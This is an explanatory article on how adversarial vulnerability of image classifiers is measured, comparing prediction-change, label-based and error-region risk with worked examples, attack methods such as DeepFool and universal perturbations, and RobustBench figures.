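# Prediction-change risk and label-based adversarial risk in image classifiers

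## Three ways to score a perturbed image

Prediction-change risk and label-based adversarial risk are two measures of how vulnerable an image classifier is to small alterations of its input. An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. Changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can often make such a network return a different label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that the network labels correctly and an altered copy that looks identical to a person but gets a wrong label. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) mention the practical worry that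 a self-driving car could classify a subtly altered stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Label-based adversarial risk counts an alteration as successful if the classifier's answer to the altered image differs from the correct label of the original. Prediction-change risk counts it as successful if the answer changes at all, whether or not the original answer was right. Checking for a change doesn't require the correct label, so researchers have often used prediction-change risk in place of label-based risk. How well this works depends on how often the classifier was wrong on the original images and on whether a small alteration can change what an image really shows. A third measure, error-region risk, accounts for the second possibility.

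### Images, norms and the perturbation ball

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. Below, x is an image, h is the classifier and h(x) is the classifier's prediction for x. The true label c(x) is the class the image belongs to. The recorded label in a dataset can be wrong, but for simplicity the definitions assume that it matches the true label.

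Standard risk is the probability that the classifier is wrong on an unperturbed image, Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], where x is drawn at random from the population of images the classifier will be used on. Researchers estimate it as the fraction of mistakes on a labelled test set. A classifier that gets 200 of MNIST's 10,000 test images wrong has an estimated standard risk of 0.02.

A norm measures how far an altered image x′ is from the original x. Subtracting x from x′ gives a list of pixel changes, called the perturbation, and the norm reduces that list to a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Most work on adversarial examples uses one of these two, according to Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality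 in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. Limits on the two norms allow quite different perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.03, the perturbation has ℓ∞ size 0.03 and ℓ2 size 0.84. Changing a single pixel by 0.84 gives the same ℓ2 size but an ℓ∞ size 28 times larger.

The perturbation ball B(x, r) contains every image within distance r of x in the chosen norm. Papers also write the radius r as α or ε. An attack is a procedure that searches the ball for an image that the classifier gives a different label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any different label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label.

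If an attack finds a suitable image in the ball around x, then one exists, but a failed attack doesn't show that none exists, because a better search might have found one. Nobody can check the whole ball, since even an MNIST digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, as Mu and Lim note. An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the risk. The definitions of risk depend only on whether a suitable image exists in the ball, even if nobody could find it.

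### What to compare the new prediction with

Suppose an attacker changes an image x into x′ and the classifier returns h(x′). Whether the attack succeeded depends on what h(x′) is compared with. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by which of three things they use for this comparison: the original prediction h(x), the true label of x, or the true label of x′.

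| Risk at radius r | Formula | What one needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change risk | Pr[some x′ in B(x, r) has h(x′) ≠ h(x)] | the classifier and unlabelled images |
| Label-based adversarial risk | Pr[some x′ in B(x, r) has h(x′) ≠ c(x)] | a label for each original image |
| Error-region risk | Pr[some x′ in B(x, r) has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)] | a true label for every image in the ball |

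Error-region risk is closest to the ordinary meaning of a mistake, since the classifier gets x′ itself wrong. The error region is the set of all inputs on which h and c disagree, and the attacker tries to push x into it. Researchers usually cannot measure this risk, because perturbed images come without labels of their own. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) give that as their reason for using the label-based definition in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*.

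Two substitutions turn prediction-change risk into error-region risk. Replacing h(x) by c(x) changes nothing if the classifier is right about the original image. Replacing c(x) by c(x′) changes nothing if every image in the ball has the same true label as the original, an assumption that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. If both conditions hold for every image, the three risks are equal. The second condition seems plausible for photographs, since the perturbed picture looks the same to a person. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who still use the 2018 taxonomy, describe the three definitions as nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. That is reasonable, but it depends on the classifier and the radius, because neither condition is part of the definitions.

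The difference is clearest at radius zero, where the ball contains only x. Label-based and error-region risk both equal standard risk there. Prediction-change risk is zero for every classifier, however inaccurate, because the ball contains no other point where the prediction could differ.

The two risks count images that the classifier already gets wrong differently. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph x of a cat "dog". The photograph adds to label-based risk at any radius, since x itself lies in the ball and is already misclassified. It adds to prediction-change risk only if some perturbation in the ball changes the prediction, and a change to the correct label, "cat", counts too. If no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction, the photograph is a stable error and does not add to prediction-change risk.

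Authors treat such images differently. Mu and Lim reserve the term "adversarial example" for cases where the classifier was right about the original. They define robustness as the probability that the classifier is right on x and that no neighbour of x receives a wrong label. This is robust accuracy, or one minus label-based adversarial risk, so errors on the original images still count against the classifier. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating a perturbation of size zero as adversarial whenever the prediction on x is wrong. Its definition is stricter in also requiring that an adversarial perturbation leave the true label unchanged.

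### Pinot and colleagues' pair of definitions

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) set the two main risks side by side in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, a paper about classifiers that add random noise to their computations. They write τ for the perturbation and α for the radius. Their adversarial α-radius risk is

Riskα(h) = E over (x, y) of [ sup over ‖τ‖ ≤ α of 1(h(x + τ) ≠ y) ].

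Here y is the label that comes with x, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The supremum over τ is therefore 1 as soon as a single perturbation in the ball produces a wrong label. The average E of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is a probability, so the formula is label-based adversarial risk in other notation. It is slightly more general, since x and y come from a joint distribution and the same image may carry different labels on different draws. Their α-radius prediction-change risk is

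PC-Riskα(h) = Pr over x of [ some τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ α has h(x + τ) ≠ h(x) ].

The label y has gone, and with it any need for the joint distribution. Only the distribution of the images remains.

Pinot and colleagues justify the exchange on the grounds that, in practice, the adversary has no access to the ground-truth distribution. They add that the literature has proposed several surrogate versions of adversarial risk to get around this, and they cite the taxonomy of Diochnos and colleagues for the list. Their reason is sound for an attacker who has only an image and a classifier. It is weaker for a researcher with a labelled test set, who can compare h(x′) with the recorded label and estimate the label-based risk directly. A lack of labels also does not show that the two risks are close.

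Prediction-change risk is also mathematically convenient because it depends only on the classifier and the images, so theorems about it can be stated without the true labels. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) stress this independence in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, and Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) use the same definition for their bounds in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*.

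### A worked example on a line

The three risks can differ even for images with a single pixel. Suppose the pixel's brightness x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true label is "bright" if x is at least 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The radius is 0.05, so an attacker can change x by up to 0.05 in either direction.

A perfect classifier also has a threshold of 0.5. A perturbation can move any input between 0.45 and 0.55 across that threshold, so the prediction-change risk is 0.10. The label-based risk is also 0.10, because h(x) = c(x) for every original input. The error-region risk is 0, because an input that crosses 0.5 changes its true label along with its prediction, so the classifier is still right.

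If the classifier's threshold moves to 0.6 while the true threshold stays at 0.5, an attacker can change the prediction for inputs between 0.55 and 0.65, so prediction-change risk is again 0.10. Label-based risk is 0.15, because inputs from 0.5 to 0.6 are already misclassified and an attacker can push those from 0.6 to 0.65 below the classifier's threshold. Truly dark inputs add nothing to this risk, since even one at 0.5 would have to move 0.1 to be classified as bright. Error-region risk is 0.20, because the error region runs from 0.5 to 0.6 and an attacker can move any input between 0.45 and 0.65 into it or leave it there.

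The last classifier labels every input "dark". Its prediction never changes, so its prediction-change risk is 0. Its label-based risk is 0.50 because it is wrong about every bright input, and under this definition no attacker can make it wrong about a dark one. Its error-region risk is 0.55 because this also counts the dark inputs between 0.45 and 0.5, which an attacker can turn into bright ones that the classifier still labels "dark".

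| Classifier | Standard risk | Prediction-change risk | Label-based adversarial risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Always "dark" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Someone choosing among these classifiers by prediction-change risk would pick the constant one, which is wrong half the time, and could not rank the other two. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks, noting that a trivial network that always makes the same incorrect prediction satisfies a criterion based only on changes in prediction. A constant classifier is an extreme case and is easy to spot from its standard risk, shown in the next column. The tie between the thresholds at 0.5 and 0.6 is a more realistic problem, because moving a decision boundary away from the true one can leave the number of inputs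 near the boundary unchanged.

Label-based risk ranks the three classifiers correctly here, but it gives the perfect classifier a risk of 0.10 because that classifier's prediction changes when the true label does. This 0.10 is the truth-change rate, ν, the probability that the ball around an input contains an input with a different true label.

### Average distance to a success

Each risk has a companion measure, which Diochnos and colleagues call robustness. While risk is the share of images on which an attack can succeed within a fixed radius, robustness is the average distance from an image to the nearest success, with no limit on the radius, so higher robustness is better. The three notions of success are the same as before. In the error-region version, for example, robustness is the average distance from x to the closest x′ with h(x′) ≠ c(x′), which is infinite for a perfect classifier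 because no such x′ exists. Mahloujifar and colleagues define the prediction-change version only for non-constant classifiers; a constant classifier's prediction is the same at every distance.

On the line, prediction-change robustness is the average distance to the threshold. It is 0.25 for the perfect classifier and 0.26 for the one with its threshold at 0.6, so the worse classifier scores slightly higher on robustness even though the two tie on risk. Label-based robustness also favors the worse classifier, by 0.255 to 0.25. It is even infinite for the classifier that always answers "dark", because no perturbation, however large, makes that classifier wrong about a dark input, and these infinite distances make the average infinite. Error-region robustness is infinite for the perfect classifier, 0.205 for the shifted one and 0.125 for the constant one.

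Diochnos and colleagues tested the three measures on a problem that is simple, like the threshold on a line, but has a long history in learning theory. The inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ (the Hamming distance). The true label is 1 if every bit in a hidden list is 1, and 0 otherwise, a rule called a monotone conjunction. The learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be 1. For each training example with label 1, it removes from the rule the bits that are 0 in that example.

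If the hidden list has 20 bits or more, fewer than one in a million random strings satisfy it, so a training set of 7,232 examples almost never contains one. FIND-S then keeps its initial rule, which predicts 0 for almost every string. Its average error on random strings is below one in 10,000. Suppose the hidden list has 30 bits. To change the prediction, an attacker must set every 0 in the string to 1, which takes about 50 flips on average. Setting only the zeros among the 30 relevant bits to 1, which takes about 15 flips, makes the prediction wrong because the true label becomes 1 while the prediction stays 0.

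The experiment, with 500 runs for each length of hidden list, confirmed this. Prediction-change and label-based robustness were nearly equal, at about half the length of the learned rule, while error-region robustness was about half the length of the true rule. High accuracy brought the first two measures close to each other but brought neither close to the error-region measure. The differences were much smaller with a different algorithm, which keeps its learned rules short. Random bit strings are also very different from photographs, so the result shows that the definitions can disagree but provides little evidence of how much they disagree on real images.

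Diochnos and colleagues conclude that error-region risk should be the default definition. They accept that the other two may serve as approximations when nobody knows the true label of x′, but want to separate what to measure from how to estimate it.

### Other names, and another "surrogate risk"

Learning theorists often use a different pair of names. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call label-based adversarial risk "constant-in-the-ball" risk, because a classifier avoids it at x only by answering c(x) throughout the ball. They call error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball" risk, because the classifier has to match the true labelling exactly throughout the ball. Diochnos and colleagues call the label-based kind "corrupted-instance risk", since the classifier has to recover the original image's label from a corrupted copy. Pydi and Jog (2019)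 match up all these names in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* and confirm that most papers use plain "adversarial risk" for constant-in-the-ball risk. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) gives the same correspondence.

Gourdeau and colleagues interpret the label-based risk as a measure of sensitivity to corrupted inputs, and the error-region risk as a measure of fidelity to the truth. They also observe that either risk can be the larger. In the line example, the label-based risk is larger for the perfect classifier and smaller for the shifted one. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), gives a more extreme example, in which the true label of a bit string depends on whether the number of ones in a chosen set of positions is odd or even. Flipping any one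 of those bits changes the label, so at radius 1 the true rule has a label-based risk of 1, while a constant classifier has a label-based risk of only 1/2 under uniform inputs. The true rule's error-region risk is always 0.

The names matter partly because recent papers still use different formulas. *SDM* (2026) compares the new prediction with the ground-truth label. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes an adversarial example in words as one that leads to an incorrect prediction, but its formula requires only a changed prediction. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) sets the ground-truth label equal to the classifier's own prediction, y = f(x), which makes the two definitions identical by assumption. Wang and colleagues noticed that in the older literature, measures of robustness at a single image usually refer to a change of prediction, while accuracy under attack refers to misclassification.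 Readers comparing the two kinds of result can easily miss this difference.

Pinot and colleagues call prediction-change risk a "surrogate" because it substitutes for a risk that involves unknown labels. In most of machine learning, "surrogate risk" means something unrelated, which Frank (2025) explains in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. Gradient descent trains a classifier in small steps, following the slope of the quantity it is meant to reduce. This doesn't work with a count of mistakes, which stays flat until a prediction flips and then jumps. Training algorithms therefore minimize the average of a loss that changes more gradually, such as the hinge loss max(1 − y·f(x), 0), where the label y is −1 or +1 and f(x) is a score whose sign gives the prediction. The adversarial version takes the worst value of that loss over the perturbation ball. Both versions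 use the label y but replace the yes-or-no count of errors, whereas prediction-change risk keeps a yes-or-no count but doesn't use the label.

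## How attacks measure a change of prediction

In practice, researchers look for a changed prediction by running an attack. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and a method for finding one. Many later attacks also search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier give a different answer, but they vary in what counts as different.

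### Szegedy and colleagues' search

The method starts with an image x, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a target label l that differs from the current prediction f(x). The task is to find the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that

f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

This is hard to solve directly. Most small adjustments to r leave the prediction as it was, so an optimizer has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replace the condition on the prediction with a penalty. The network's loss for label l, written loss(x + r, l), varies continuously and is small when the network gives l a high probability. They minimize

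c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping the pixels in range. The weight c sets the price of a large perturbation. If c is very high, the best r is close to zero and the prediction stays the same. If c is very low, r can grow until the prediction becomes l. A search over c then looks for the smallest perturbation that still succeeds. (The paper describes this as finding the minimum c, but since c multiplies the size of r, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that works.)

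For each value of c, the attack solves the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that estimates a function's curvature from its slopes at the most recent steps. The "box" is the permitted range of pixel values. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the optimizer can stop at a low point that isn't the lowest, and the result is an approximation of the closest image. With a convex loss, the procedure would find the closest image exactly.

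The true label appears nowhere in this procedure, so the target can even be the correct label of a misclassified image.

Szegedy and colleagues still rely on labels when they use the method. They describe adversarial examples as perturbed copies of correctly classified images, and they report the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy to 0%, which requires labels to calculate. They also assume that imperceptibly small perturbations do not normally change an image's class, which is the truth proximity assumption. If the starting predictions are also correct, this assumption makes the three risks equal.

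### Distance and accuracy on MNIST

The MNIST experiments covered six models. Three are linear classifiers that differ only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two are networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The last is a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for a 784-pixel image is the ℓ2 norm of the change divided by 28.

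| Model | Training error | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder, 400 units | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The linear model with the heaviest weight decay needed the largest distortion, 0.14, or about 3.9 in the ℓ2 norm. The network with 200 units per layer needed less than half of that. But the linear model got 20% of the test images wrong, 13 times as many as the network. Ranking the six models by distance alone would put the least accurate one first. A large distance means that the images are far from the decision boundary, but some of them may be on the wrong side of it.

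The averages also don't show how the two models compare at any particular radius. The network is clearly better with no perturbation, but the linear model may overtake it at some larger radius. Finding that radius would require the distance for each image.

It is also unclear whether the linear model's average includes images it already misclassified. These need no perturbation to bring accuracy to 0%, so they could count as zeros. If the 21.2% of training images that the model got wrong did count as zeros, the average for the correctly classified ones would be about 0.18 rather than 0.14. The two networks with hidden layers made no training errors, so their figures don't have this ambiguity.

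### DeepFool's linear steps

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) made the search much faster and dropped the target label. It defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest r for which the prediction on x + r differs from the prediction on x. The size of r is the distance used in prediction-change robustness, except that *DeepFool* divides it by the ℓ2 norm of the image before averaging.

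The method builds on a case with an exact answer. Suppose a classifier has two labels and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, and predicts one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The shortest path to the boundary runs along w, and the perturbation that reaches it is

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

For example, if an image has two pixels, both 0.5, and the score is f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5, then the image's score is 1 and ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. The perturbation is therefore (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2. It moves the image to (0.38, 0.34), where the score is 0. To cross the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which brings the score to −0.02 and changes the prediction.

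If the image's true label is negative, the classifier misclassifies the image before any perturbation. DeepFool still records a distance of about 0.2, while a label-based measure would record 0.

A neural network's score is nonlinear, so DeepFool approximates it with a linear function at the current image, steps to the point where the approximation reaches zero, and repeats until the prediction changes. For an image with a single pixel, this is Newton's method for finding the root of an equation. If the score is x² − 0.25, the boundary is at 0.5, and a search that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.589, then 0.507, then 0.50004. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so the extra 2% is needed to change the prediction.

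With more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to each other label and steps towards the nearest. It divides the gap between the predicted label's score and the other label's score by the length of the difference between their gradients, which measures how fast the gap can close. A label whose score is 0.5 below the predicted label's, with a gradient difference of length 5, is about 0.1 away. A label whose score is 1 below, with a gradient difference of length 20, is about 0.05 away, so a label with a lower score can be nearer.

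DeepFool greedily takes the step that looks best each time, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it may not find the smallest perturbation. In their tests, it still found slightly smaller perturbations than Szegedy and colleagues' method. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the average relative perturbation was 0.023 for DeepFool and 0.024 for the other method. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the other method took more than 50.

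The robustness scores are averages over the whole test set, including misclassified images. This matters most on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the networks of the time made many mistakes. CaffeNet, with a 42.6% error rate, scored 0.0027, and GoogLeNet, with 31.3%, scored 0.0019, so the less accurate network again looked more robust. If misclassified images were typically as far from a boundary as the others, setting their distances to zero would reduce the scores to about 0.0015 and 0.0013. CaffeNet's score would still be higher, but by 19% rather than 42%.

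### Universal perturbations and the fooling rate

DeepFool computes a separate perturbation for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) uses it to build a single perturbation v that changes the predictions on most images. The algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. If the current v doesn't change the prediction on an image, DeepFool finds the smallest addition that does, and the algorithm adds it to v. If v is then too large, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest perturbation of permitted size. It stops when v changes the prediction on a chosen share of the set.

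The fooling rate is the proportion of images whose predicted label changes when a perturbation v is added. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built perturbations from 10,000 training images and tested them on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10, on a scale where the brightest pixels are around 250, the fooling rate was 77.8% for the VGG-19 network, 93.3% for CaffeNet and 93.7% for VGG-F, with VGG-19 the lowest and VGG-F the highest of the networks tested.

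The paper treats a fooled image as a misclassified one, but the fooling rate doesn't measure misclassification. Suppose CaffeNet's standard risk on these images was the 42.6% reported with DeepFool. Its prediction was then originally right on 57.4% of images, and it stayed the same under v on 6.7%, so v turned a right answer into a wrong one on at least 50.7% of all images. It is unknown how many of CaffeNet's original errors v corrected. If v corrected all of them, the error rate on the perturbed images could be as low as 50.7%, and if it corrected none, as high as 100%. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, in GoogLeNet, that a universal perturbation pushes most images towards a few dominant labels, which would seldom be the right labels for misclassified images.

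Later work defines the fooling rate in two ways. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) keeps the original definition, the proportion of samples whose label changes. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against target recognition in radar images, defines it as the proportion of correctly classified images that become misclassified. By that definition, CaffeNet's 93.3% would be between 88% and 100%. Fooling rates have risen since 2016. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), a new method reached 97.19% on AlexNet, compared with 84.28% for the original algorithm.

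### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack finds for x, and d*(x) the size of the smallest one that exists, so that d(x) ≥ d*(x). At radius r, the attack misses the images for which d*(x) ≤ r < d(x), so it overestimates robust accuracy by the fraction of images it misses. The fooling rate of a universal attack is a lower bound on prediction-change risk both because the attack can miss successful perturbations and because it must use the same perturbation for every image, whereas the risk allows a different one for each.

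Measured robustness depends heavily on how well an attack searches for perturbations. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused the network with 200 units per layer to misclassify 4.3% of images. Their attack caused errors on every image with perturbations that averaged 0.065, less than a quarter the size of the noise. Testing with random noise alone would have made the network look robust.

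Weak attacks can mislead in the same way. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of attacks and gave each an "optimality" score, which is 100% if, for every image, the attack matches the smallest perturbation that any of them found. The best ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 scored 92.9%. Two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6% and 32.3%, so the distances it finds are now poor estimates of the true minimum. The score compares attacks only with one another, and the true minimum may be smaller than any perturbation they found.

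*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) reports an experiment in which an attack missed perturbations that existed. Shirian and colleagues limited the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and then also capped the change to any single pixel value. Every perturbation allowed with the cap is also allowed without it, so the cap cannot increase the true risk. Yet against one ImageNet network, the same attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without the cap and on 67.25% with it, because the cap made the search easier. The risk without the cap must therefore be at least 67.25% on those images, which is higher than the attack measured directly.

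Even a standard test can overestimate a classifier's robustness. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses to rank classifiers. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built a larger set of minimum-distance attacks and tested both sets on 30 classifiers trained to resist attack. For one ImageNet classifier at an ℓ2 radius of 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. Such a large gap was unusual, and AutoAttack was often slightly better for the ℓ∞ norm.

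In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe the result of an attack as a tractable surrogate for the true adversarial risk, and warn that a model may do better on the surrogate without lowering that risk. With stronger attacks, they cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

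Exact distances can be computed for small networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) starts with the perturbation an attack found and uses Reluplex, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to search for the smallest one that exists. Some runs timed out.

### What happens to images that were already wrong

An attack's success rate also depends on how existing mistakes are counted. Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 images. Within some radius, an attack makes it wrong on 400 of those 800 and changes the prediction on 150 of the other 200. For this one run, the success rate among correctly classified images is 50%. The label-based risk is at least 60%, because the 200 existing mistakes count too, and the prediction-change risk is at least 55%, because 550 predictions changed.

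Recent minimum-distance attacks mostly use the label-based count. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) minimize the number of changed pixel values (the ℓ0 norm) while requiring a prediction other than the true label. They note that an image the classifier already gets wrong needs no perturbation. Scionis and colleagues set the same requirement, and their robust accuracy curves start from ordinary accuracy at radius zero. AttackBench's appendix defines success as a changed prediction, as DeepFool does, but its scores also start from ordinary accuracy, so existing mistakes count as successes at distance zero. Shirian and colleagues calculate success rates only on images the classifier got right.

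| Attack or benchmark | What counts as success | Images already misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | a changed prediction | enter at the distance to another prediction |
| Universal perturbations | a changed prediction | count if the prediction changes |
| σ-zero | any label but the true one | enter at distance 0 |
| AttackBench | a changed prediction in the formula | enter at distance 0 in the scores |
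| Adversarial Frontiers | any label but the true one | enter at distance 0 |
| Shirian and colleagues | an error on a correctly classified image | do not enter |

If a paper reports standard risk, a reader can convert its success rate among correctly classified images to label-based adversarial risk. The label-based risk is the standard risk plus the success rate multiplied by the share of correctly classified images, or 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 in the example. A fooling rate based on changed predictions can't be converted this way because it doesn't show how many of the changes were on images that were already misclassified.

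## The exact gap between prediction-change risk and label-based risk

Separating correctly classified images from misclassified ones gives an exact relation between prediction-change risk and label-based risk. The two differ only in whether they count stable errors, which are misclassified images whose predicted label stays the same throughout the ball.

### The identity

If the classifier is right about an image x, then h(x) = c(x), so a perturbed copy's prediction differs from the label exactly when it differs from h(x). Such an image counts towards both risks or neither. If the classifier is wrong about x, x counts towards label-based risk at any radius. An image therefore counts towards label-based risk exactly when the classifier gets it wrong or some perturbation in the ball changes its prediction. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* gives the equivalent condition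 for label-based robustness, which requires a correct prediction on the original point and a constant prediction around it.

| Original prediction | Some perturbation changes it | No perturbation changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | counts towards both risks | counts towards neither |
| Wrong | counts towards both risks | stable error: counts towards label-based risk only |

Adding up the probabilities gives

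label-based risk = prediction-change risk + Pr[stable error].

Label-based risk is therefore never below prediction-change risk. Stable errors are a subset of all errors, so the gap is at most the standard risk. In the earlier threshold example, the classifier with threshold 0.6 has stable errors between 0.5 and 0.55, which account for the difference between its label-based risk of 0.15 and its prediction-change risk of 0.10.

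The same table also gives the rise in risk under attack:

label-based risk − standard risk = Pr[right, but some perturbation changes the prediction].

Label-based risk equals standard risk plus the probability that an image is classified correctly but an allowed perturbation changes the prediction. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the 2019 paper that introduced the training method TRADES, starts from the same split. This probability can't exceed prediction-change risk, which also counts any misclassified images whose predictions can change. If a classifier has a standard risk of 6% and a prediction-change risk of 20%, its label-based risk must be between 20% and 26%.

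The derivation holds for any norm, any number of classes, and either a finite test set or a whole population. It also doesn't assume truth proximity, because neither risk depends on the true label of a perturbed image.

With only two classes, if the prediction on a misclassified image changes, it must change to the correct class. Every misclassified image that adds to prediction-change risk therefore does so because its prediction can become correct.

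### Stable errors disappear as the ball grows

At radius zero, every error is stable, so the gap equals the standard risk. The gap never widens as the radius grows. A larger ball contains every perturbation that a smaller one does, so an error can stop being stable but can't become stable again.

Diochnos and colleagues derived exact formulas for both risks in a bit-string problem, which show how quickly the gap can close. Suppose the true rule gives label 1 to strings in which two particular bits are 1, while the learned rule requires those two bits and six others. The learned rule is wrong when the two relevant bits are 1 and at least one of the six unnecessary bits is 0, which is true of 63 of the 256 settings of the eight bits, or 24.6%. To change such a prediction, an attacker has to flip every 0 among the six unnecessary bits, so an error is stable at radius r if more than r of those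 six bits are 0.

| Bits the attacker may flip | Prediction-change risk | Stable errors | Label-based risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 22.3% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 16.4% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 8.6% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 63.7% | 2.7% | 66.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% | 0.4% | 85.9% |
| 6 | 96.5% | 0% | 96.5% |

With one flip allowed, prediction-change risk is about a seventh of label-based risk. If the true rule also required all eight bits, the classifier would make no errors on unperturbed strings, and its prediction-change risk would still be 3.5%. With six flips allowed, the two risks are equal even though the classifier is wrong on a quarter of the unperturbed strings. A high standard risk allows a large gap, but the gap depends on how many of the errors are stable.

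### What the RobustBench figures imply

Most papers on robust classifiers report two percentages: clean accuracy, which is one minus standard risk, and robust accuracy, which is one minus label-based risk. These are enough to place prediction-change risk in an interval:

clean accuracy − robust accuracy ≤ prediction-change risk ≤ 1 − robust accuracy.

Suppose a model has 95% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy. Its label-based risk is 30%, of which 5 percentage points are errors on the original images. Its prediction-change risk is 25% if all those errors are stable and 30% if none are.

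The table applies this to leading entries on RobustBench. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures for the ℓ∞ norm come from the RobustBench leaderboards. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the others with the project's software. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The radii are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Label-based risk | Prediction-change risk |
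|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 26.29% | 19.97% to 26.29% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 15.03% | 10.57% to 15.03% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 57.34% | 32.56% to 57.34% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 40.32% | 18.94% to 40.32% |

These models aren't new. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that the most recent model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

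On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, the interval is about 6 points wide, so prediction-change risk gives a fair idea of label-based risk. On ImageNet it is more than 21 points wide, and as much as half of the label-based risk could consist of stable errors. The ImageNet model's label-based risk is 14 points higher than the CIFAR-10 model's, but its prediction-change risk could be lower. (The radii differ, so this isn't a contest between the two models.)

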